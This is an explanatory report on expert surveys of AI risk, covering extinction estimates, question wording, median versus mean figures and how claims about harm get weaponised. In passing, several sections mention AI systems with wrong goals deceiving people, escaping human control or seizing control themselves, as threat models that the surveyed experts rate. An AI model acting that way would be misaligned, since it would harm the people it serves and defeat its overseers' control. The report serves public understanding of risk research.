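# Disputed claims about AI's harms: expert estimates, motives and public uncertainty

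## What is disputed about AI's harms, and what would count as weaponising the dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing, recognising faces or planning. Some of its harms are familiar. Criminals use it for fraud, and programs that sort job applicants can treat one group worse than another. Other harms are possible in the future, the gravest being human extinction. Experts' estimates of these future harms differ by orders of magnitude. People on each side also question the other's motives, accusing it of using the uncertainty for its own ends.

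Two findings from 2026 can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) polled 272 experts, whose average answers gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that only 3% of the AI researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their main worry. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. For Saeri and colleagues, a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for only one worry, and a person can take a danger seriously while naming another first.

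### Four disputes

Arguments about AI risk often treat four disputes as one: whether a harm is happening, how likely a future harm is, how bad it would be, and which harm deserves attention first.

Investigators can, in principle, establish whether a harm is happening. For example, they can count frauds that used a cloned voice, or compare a hiring program's scores for men and women. They may still disagree about causes, such as whether people lost their jobs because of AI or a weak economy, but better data usually helps.

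Forecasters cannot estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented harm from past records, so they rely on a causal account of how fast AI systems will improve, whether people will keep control of them, and whether mistakes will leave time for correction. Their estimates can differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who thinks it is effectively zero. People informally call such a figure p(doom), but they do not always mean the same outcome or the same period.

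How bad a harm would be is partly a question of numbers and partly one of values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) compared what two guests said about AI companions in separate episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Eugenia Kuyda held that conversational AI can reduce loneliness and that its makers can measure the improvement. Andrew Huberman preferred real human contact and doubted that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the same good. His argument doesn't contradict her measurements, so surveying more lonely people would not settle whether the two kinds of comfort are equivalent.

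Which harm deserves attention first depends on more than likelihood and severity. Risk managers commonly multiply the probability of an event by the loss it would bring. By that rule, a 1% chance of a million deaths is as bad as 10,000 certain deaths. Two people who accept these numbers may still disagree about priorities, one because a government can help the victims of the certain harm now, the other because the larger loss might be impossible to reverse. The rule becomes unstable for extinction, because the loss is so large that the result depends almost entirely on a small probability that nobody can measure.

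Attention and money are also limited. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two research communities in a continuing struggle over both. AI safety researchers mostly work to anticipate dangers from more capable systems, while AI ethics researchers have concentrated on injustice and tangible harm. But the harms may be too connected to rank separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated power could make one another worse until together they amounted to an existential catastrophe. He claims only that this is plausible enough to study. If harms do combine in this way, some work on ordinary harms also addresses the existential risk.

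There is some evidence that the dispute over AI's current harms is separate from the dispute over extinction. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values, then looked for where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, current facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, while forecasts and causal beliefs made up about two thirds of those disagreements. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and the researchers analysed what people said, which may differ from what motivated them. Still, the result suggests that a complete record of today's harms would leave much of the argument about extinction unresolved.

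### From the open letters of 2023 to late 2026

The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that the danger was speculative and the warnings a distraction, and some suspected a manoeuvre to avoid regulation, as Sætra and Danaher (2023) recorded in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. Politicians still took up the warnings. Ursula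 von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's language to the European Parliament that September, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue?*. California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In 2025 the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both predicted disaster, while the influential essay *AI as Normal Technology* took the other side. The two surveys with apparently conflicting results appeared in March and June 2026, and in September an AI researcher resigned with a public warning.

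### The main positions

Those who put extinction first do so because nobody can recover from it. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, an essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), says extinction could be more likely than not and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. Someone who puts the chance at only 5% may also rank extinction above everything else because of what is at stake. At either probability, the position requires a believable route by which people would lose control, and some measure available now that would make the loss less likely.

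Those who put present harms first point to people whom AI systems are already hurting. The legal scholar Ryan Calo responded to the May 2023 statement by saying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by accelerating inequality, damaging the integrity of information and exploiting natural resources. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsupported claims and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contains the harsher criticism that the existential-risk narrative is an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. The demand for evidence is reasonable but hard to meet, because an event that can happen only once leaves no record beforehand, whether or not it is coming.

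A third group sees AI as a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to describe a technology that people can control and that changes society through slow adoption. They count electricity as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. They take accidents, arms races and misuse seriously, but their remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue for resilience rather than restrictions on what companies may release, but admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Their case depends heavily on how fast AI's abilities spread through the economy, because resilience may come too late if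 institutions cannot adapt in time.

Others see fear of AI as the larger danger, because delay would deprive people of the medicines, education and wealth that AI could bring. Sætra and Danaher do not hold this view, but they accept its premise that precautions against an exaggerated risk can do more harm than the risk itself. LeCun gives two reasons to think the risk is exaggerated. He says that each person's AI assistant would screen out manipulative AI, much as a filter stops spam, and that defenders have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second attempt, so a history of successful countermeasures is little reassurance.

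Few people fit one of these descriptions exactly. Like those who fear over-regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic controls, but they also want governments to put effort into protection.

### Median and mean

Much of the quarrel is over averages, and the word covers two different things. Suppose that five researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

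(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 64) / 5 = 80 / 5 = 16%

A few very high answers raise the mean but barely move the median. If the most worried researcher had said 24% instead of 64%, the mean would have fallen to 8% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

The invented figures are close to real ones. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers one version of the question. The answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so someone could truthfully quote 16% to alarm an audience or 5% to calm it.

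### What makes a claim a weapon

Choosing the more convenient average is a small example of what people call weaponising. A weaponised claim is a claim about harm, true or false, that a speaker selects, distorts or times to defeat an opponent or win an advantage, with little regard for whether it informs. It can exaggerate a danger or play one down, as tobacco companies did when they manufactured doubt about the science of smoking.

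Honest disagreement, motivated reasoning and open advocacy all differ from weaponising the dispute. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates are about 99 percentage points apart, but that gap alone is no reason to think either is deceiving anyone. In motivated reasoning, a person judges evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, often without noticing. An engineer with shares in an AI company may sincerely find the sceptics more convincing, and a campaigner who has spent ten years trying to prevent extinction may sincerely find their arguments weak. Open advocacy is deliberately selective, but the audience knows it. When a lobbyist names her client and argues her client's side, listeners can discount what she says.

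The fact that a claim benefits the speaker is poor evidence of weaponising, because almost any claim about AI benefits somebody. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, argues that uncertainty has turned risk assessment into strategic gamesmanship between states, and that American talk of existential risk presents American technology companies as essential partners in controlling it. The essay may describe the effect correctly without showing that anyone intended it. Accusations of bad faith can also be used to weaponise the dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "radical confrontation" for efforts aimed mainly at discrediting the other side, and they warn that attributing bad intentions to opponents can replace engaging with their work.

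Something more observable than motive is needed, and three tests supply it:

1. Does the speaker say in private what they say in public?
2. Do they leave out qualifications that they know about?
3. Do they hide who pays?

A contradiction between private and public statements is the most telling sign, but it is the hardest to find because it usually emerges only through a leak, a lawsuit or a former colleague. Omitting a qualification is easier to detect but can have an innocent explanation, such as a short speaking slot, so it matters whether the speaker knew of the qualification and had room for it. Hidden funding shows that somebody wanted to conceal an interest, but not that the speaker disbelieves the claim.

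The director of an invented company, Alder, fails all three tests. Alder builds large AI models and wants the government to license them. She tells a parliamentary committee that "researchers see a 16% chance of human extinction". Her briefing note also included the median, 5%, and an explanation that the question covered severe loss of human control as well as extinction, but she mentions neither, despite having twenty minutes to speak. She praises a supporting report from an institute without saying that Alder finances it. A month earlier, she had written to her board that she thought the danger remote and that licences would keep smaller rivals out of the market.

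Suppose instead that her letter to the board had said she was frightened and would want licences even if they cost Alder money. The omissions and the hidden funding would still count against her, but she would probably be a sincere advocate who had cut corners. Her letter doesn't change the researchers' survey answers in either case, and the committee would still have to decide on other grounds whether licences are a good idea. It would also have to ask Alder's rivals the same questions, because one of them might tell it that AI is harmless while keeping quiet about failures in its own tests.

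## What have surveys of AI experts found?

The 16% that Alder's director quoted comes from the best-known survey in the field, but other surveys have produced very different figures. Some researchers asked experts how likely extinction is. Others asked about disasters in the next few years, the danger that worries people most, or whether AI will do more good than harm.

### How likely is extinction?

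AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers responded in 2016, or 21% of those contacted. In the summer of 2022, 738 responded (17%). In October 2023, the group expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 responded (15%). Most of the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the rounds.

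AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions about AI's dangers by obscuring the topic in its invitations, paying people to answer and sending many reminders, according to its *FAQ*. AI Impacts also names its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on existential risk.

AI Impacts asked everyone in the 2023 round a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022.

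Other measures changed while that figure held steady. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate for such an outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents a more direct question, in three randomly assigned versions. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the mean answer was 16.2%. The second asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added a 100-year limit to the first. The median was 10% for the second version and 5% for the other two, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could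 cause the outcome. Across these three versions and the general question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%.

These answers are three years old and predate the AI systems that people use today. Forecasts were already changing quickly. In 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and about fourteen months later the date was 2047. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked members of an online forum for newer figures, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They do not appear to have come out by December 2026.

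Other teams have also surveyed researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* summarises their results. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues put the general question about the long run to authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts had used. The 524 who answered gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who work on language whether AI's decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. The question didn't ask how probable the catastrophe was, so someone who put it at 1% might have agreed.

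The same year, Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The tournament had far fewer participants than the AI Impacts surveys, and its question covered only extinction, not a permanent loss of control that people survive.

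The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field polled those who planned to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Nine people put it at 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, equal to the median among AI researchers in 2023.

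A selection effect explains at least part of this, because people who think the danger is tiny are unlikely to spend a career on preventing it or be invited to such a summit. The result is good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe, but poor evidence of what AI experts in general believe. The 59 also did not all have extinction in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which that person thought might not make the future bad.

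The newest estimates treat AI's danger separately from its speed of progress, and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a standing panel. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) described it. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years.

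The panel answered for two imagined worlds. In one, progress is slow, and by 2030 AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the other it is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
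|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, from a very low base. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both explained the gap by saying that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after a smaller disaster. Some expected early accidents to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

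Each of the six figures depends on an assumption about the pace of progress, so none is a forecast of what will happen. Quoting the 10% without mentioning rapid progress omits the condition it depends on. The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause, such as war or disease. The median expert attributed about two thirds of that total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

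### Disasters in the next few years

Saeri and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, set a lower bar for catastrophe than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a nearer date. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all.

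MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed people with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Participants included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from large companies. Some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

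Looking five years ahead, experts spread 100 percentage points for each risk over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI's risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. A harm counted as catastrophic if it met any one of several conditions, including a loss of $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or an intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

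The financial condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial because some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year. The researchers also point out that the conditions may not be equally grave, so if two experts both answered 15%, one might have pictured a costly wave of cybercrime and the other a million deaths.

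Under business as usual, the experts gave these average chances of catastrophe to the five risks that they rated most severe overall:

- 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, from an accident or from an AI system with the wrong goals
- 21.0% for people using AI in cyberattacks or weapons
- 18.0% for the concentration of power and wealth
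- 16.6% for a competitive race that leads developers to release unsafe systems
- 12.8% for false or misleading information

The experts thought modest safeguards would help a good deal. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for a competitive race. It stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. It was at least 5% for all 24 risks. But the experts had very little detail about the safeguards, and different people may have imagined quite different policies.

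The headline result, at least 10% for each of 18 risks, invites a mistake. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%

Nobody on the panel gave that answer or was asked for it. Saeri and colleagues warn against the inference because catastrophes would probably occur together. For instance, a war fought with AI weapons could also concentrate power and flood the public with false information, and the calculation would count that one catastrophe three times.

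Each estimate also rests on fewer than the full 272 experts, because they rated only the risks they knew about. As many as 163 rated AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 rated environmental harm. People who specialise in a danger may well think it worse than others do. The researchers acknowledge this, and that 79% of their experts came from Europe or North America.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a smaller disaster too, one event in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought it 62% likely before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Most often they expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure such as power grids. Supposing that such an event does occur, the experts saw one chance in four that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians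 gives a rough figure for the next few years:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16, or 16%

The MIT and Queensland experts gave a higher figure than this for dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their threshold was far higher than 50 deaths. Part of the difference may be that Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians. Their definition also included harms to rights and democracy, which the institute's did not. The two groups may also differ in outlook, since the Delphi panel was made up of risk specialists, while the institute recruited from a wider range of fields.

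### Which worry comes first?

Unlike the questions above, which all asked people to put a number on a danger already named, a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let researchers name their own. The team used a public archive of research papers to list people who had posted work on AI between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they wrote to 99,516 of them, without offering payment. By late July, 7,595 had started the survey and 5,318 had finished it. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started; about 5.3% finished. After removing people who had not confirmed their consent, the team had 4,260 responses from 92 countries. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

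In reply to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people gave written answers. Researchers sorted these into 51 categories, sometimes placing one answer in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3.4%, ranked below hype (5.1%) and is the source of the widely quoted 3%.

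The ranking depends on where the researchers drew the lines between categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3% figure is incomplete on its own. A separate category, for keeping AI under control and in line with human values, had 4.0%. Two smaller ones covered the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk these come to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. A single category for "advanced AI that escapes human control" might therefore have rivalled malicious use for first place. But nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so if those had been merged too, worries about what people do with AI would still have been well ahead.

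Respondents' main worries varied with their beliefs about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like ability. About half (51%) agreed that it is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or control, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who did not.

UCL's result is consistent with that of AI Impacts, which had found much the same order of worries. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Next came dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their people,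 both at 73%. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. So researchers put misinformation first even in the survey that supporters of the extinction warnings quote most often. The answers do not show whether respondents rated a scenario highly because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be terrible.

No single risk dominated the concerns of the Delphi panel, whose members study AI's risks for a living. Each expert chose three main concerns from all 24 risks, including those outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks were on 26.8% of the lists, the concentration of power on 23.5%, and disinformation and influence campaigns on 22.1%. These choices did not always match their ratings of severity. Unsafe reliance on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth for severity, perhaps because it is already familiar from daily life.

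### Hope and fear in the same person

Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried about advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

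UCL's respondents were even more optimistic. About 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. The 87% includes people who see an even balance, so fewer than 87% expect AI to do more good than harm. The question also didn't cover how bad the worst case might be, so a researcher who expects large benefits and a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably have given either answer.

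Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists to see how they combined views of AI's risks and benefits. About 8% of the scientists they contacted took part. The researchers used a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers rather than averaging the answers. The largest group, 40.9%, was ambivalent, which the researchers define as seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were ambiguous, 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. An average would have hidden the ambivalent group, because a person who sees high risks and high benefits can get the same middle score as one who sees little of either.

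### Where the surveys agree

None of the surveys suggests that experts dismiss AI's harms. Only 1.4% of the answers to UCL's question were that nothing about AI was worrying, and Bao and colleagues classed 0.2% of scientists as indifferent. For each of AI Impacts' eleven scenarios, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The typical expert did not think extinction more likely than not in any survey, even among the 59 safety leaders.

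Experts in these surveys also disagreed widely, so a claim about what "AI experts believe" usually describes the middle of a very wide range of views. The safety leaders' answers ran from 5% to 95%. In the UCL survey, no worry made up more than about one in nine answers, and no risk appeared on much more than a quarter of the Delphi experts' lists.

Experts rank the misuse of AI high among their concerns in almost every survey, whether for crime, propaganda, cyberattacks or the pursuit of power. Even among the safety leaders, 73% wanted their field to put more effort into the danger that a few people could use AI to seize control, but on average they leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger that AI systems might seize control themselves.

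Most experts favoured more precaution when researchers asked about remedies. In 2023, 70% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Two thirds of UCL's respondents would hold the people who create AI systems responsible for the systems' effects, and the Delphi experts assigned the main responsibility to developers and governments. AI Impacts' respondents were divided on slowing AI down. When asked in 2023 which pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one, 39% a faster one and 27% the current speed.

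The table lists the main surveys in the order they took place, except for Bao and colleagues, which is listed by year of publication. Percentages in the third column are response rates.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question about harm | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2016 | 352 AI authors (21%) | Chance that high-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run effect | Median 5% |
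| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2022 round | June to August 2022 | 738 AI authors (17%) | The same | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 round | October 2023 | 2,778 AI authors (15%) | The same, and three versions of a direct question about extinction or disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 9%; direct question, median 5% or 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers (7.6%) | The one thing that worries them most | Malicious use 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, existential risk 3.4% |
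| Bao and colleagues | 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists (8%) | How great they think AI's risks and benefits are | 40.9% see high risks and high benefits |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk (20% of tracked invitations) | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe within five years | At least 10% for 18 risks under business as usual |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people due to attend a summit | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
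| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | May to June 2026 | Standing panel of experts (339 in 2025) | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100; chance of a smaller disaster by 2050 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid; smaller disaster 62% |

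## How much do the figures depend on how the question is asked?

Much of the difference between these results comes from how the questions were asked. Researchers have to decide how bad an outcome must be to count, what form the answer should take, whether to ask how likely the outcome is or how worried people are, and whom to survey. Any of these decisions can change the headline figure, and in one experiment a different way of asking changed it by a factor of 750,000.

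### How bad is a catastrophe?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to conflict mainly because the figures being compared use different thresholds for harm. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, roughly 20 to 270 times the panel's medians for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. But Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and the institute used the same sum in its question about a smaller disaster. The panel's median for that disaster was 62% by 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is within the range that the Delphi experts gave their five most severe risks.

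Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Here are two invented panels of three experts:

| | Chance by 2050 | Chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens | Chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| | 62% | 25% | 15.5% |
| | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Panel B | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| | 62% | 60% | 37.2% |
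| | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

Both panels have medians of 62% and 25%, which multiply to 15.5%. But the median expert's own estimate for 2031 is 12% in Panel A and 22.5% in Panel B. We would need the individual answers to tell which panel is more like the real one.

The two groups also counted losses differently, with the institute asking about a single event and Saeri and colleagues asking about the harm from a whole category of risk. Americans, for example, reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, some of it from crimes unrelated to AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the institute's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many separate thefts could therefore add up to nearly $100 billion in a year without any one of them being a disaster. The 16% also covers AI events of every kind, while the Delphi experts rated each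 risk separately, so the two groups agree less closely than they appear to.

Changing the threshold can also widen or narrow the relative gap between groups. In Karger and colleagues' 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, about twice the median superforecaster's 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For human extinction, the median expert's estimate was 6%, six times the median superforecaster's 1%.

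Even a question about extinction has to set a threshold. In a comment on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (2023), Vasco Grilo pointed out that the tournament's extinction questions required the population to fall to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994% of humanity. He suspected that many forecasters had pictured a loss of 99% to 99.99%. A loss of that size would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive at today's population, and is presumably much more likely than a fall to 5,000.

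### Three versions of one question

The three versions of AI Impacts' direct question in 2023 were partly a test of wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports how many people answered each one and how many gave a high estimate:

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Share who gave it at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
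| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second version had the highest median, although it is narrower than the first. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, but a reader comparing the medians would conclude that mentioning control doubled researchers' fear.

The last column suggests a simpler explanation. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median is 5% if 47% of a group say 10% or more, but 10% if 51% do. That four-point difference was enough to double the median, and in samples of this size chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The 100-year limit lowered the share, as a time limit logically should, by six points, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that difference. But the median stayed at 5%,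 so anyone who compared only medians would have missed the more reliable difference and noticed the doubtful one.

Wording changed the same researchers' forecasts of dates much more. AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely, and others how likely it would be after a given number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds much like asking when they could do every task that way. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance for tasks by 2047 and for occupations by 2116.

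*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers some possible reasons for this gap of 69 years. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without serious disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including one that asked people to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking first of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant.

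### Percentages and odds

The factor of 750,000 comes from a test on the public, a survey of 912 college graduates that Karger and colleagues ran alongside the tournament. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%.

The researchers then put the question differently to people from the same sample. They first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer for extinction was now 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate had shrunk by a factor of:

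15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

The typical estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the new answers mean the typical respondent thought humanity was less likely to die out this century than a newborn is to become president.

One possible explanation is that asking for percentages pushed the first answers up. People mostly see percentages used for ordinary uncertainties, such as a party's chance of winning an election. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but remote may write 1% or 5% because those are small numbers on a scale that runs to 100. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards a number already in view.

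The other reading is that the examples pulled the second answers down. After thinking about lightning and the presidency, people may feel that odds in the millions are about right. Asking for odds may have a similar effect even without examples, because people know odds from lotteries.

Karger and colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their test cannot show which change explains the result. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed an experiment that could. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as death by lightning (0.0003%). Another would see mostly common events written as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If only the first group gave tiny estimates, the examples would be the cause. The reverse result would point to the format.

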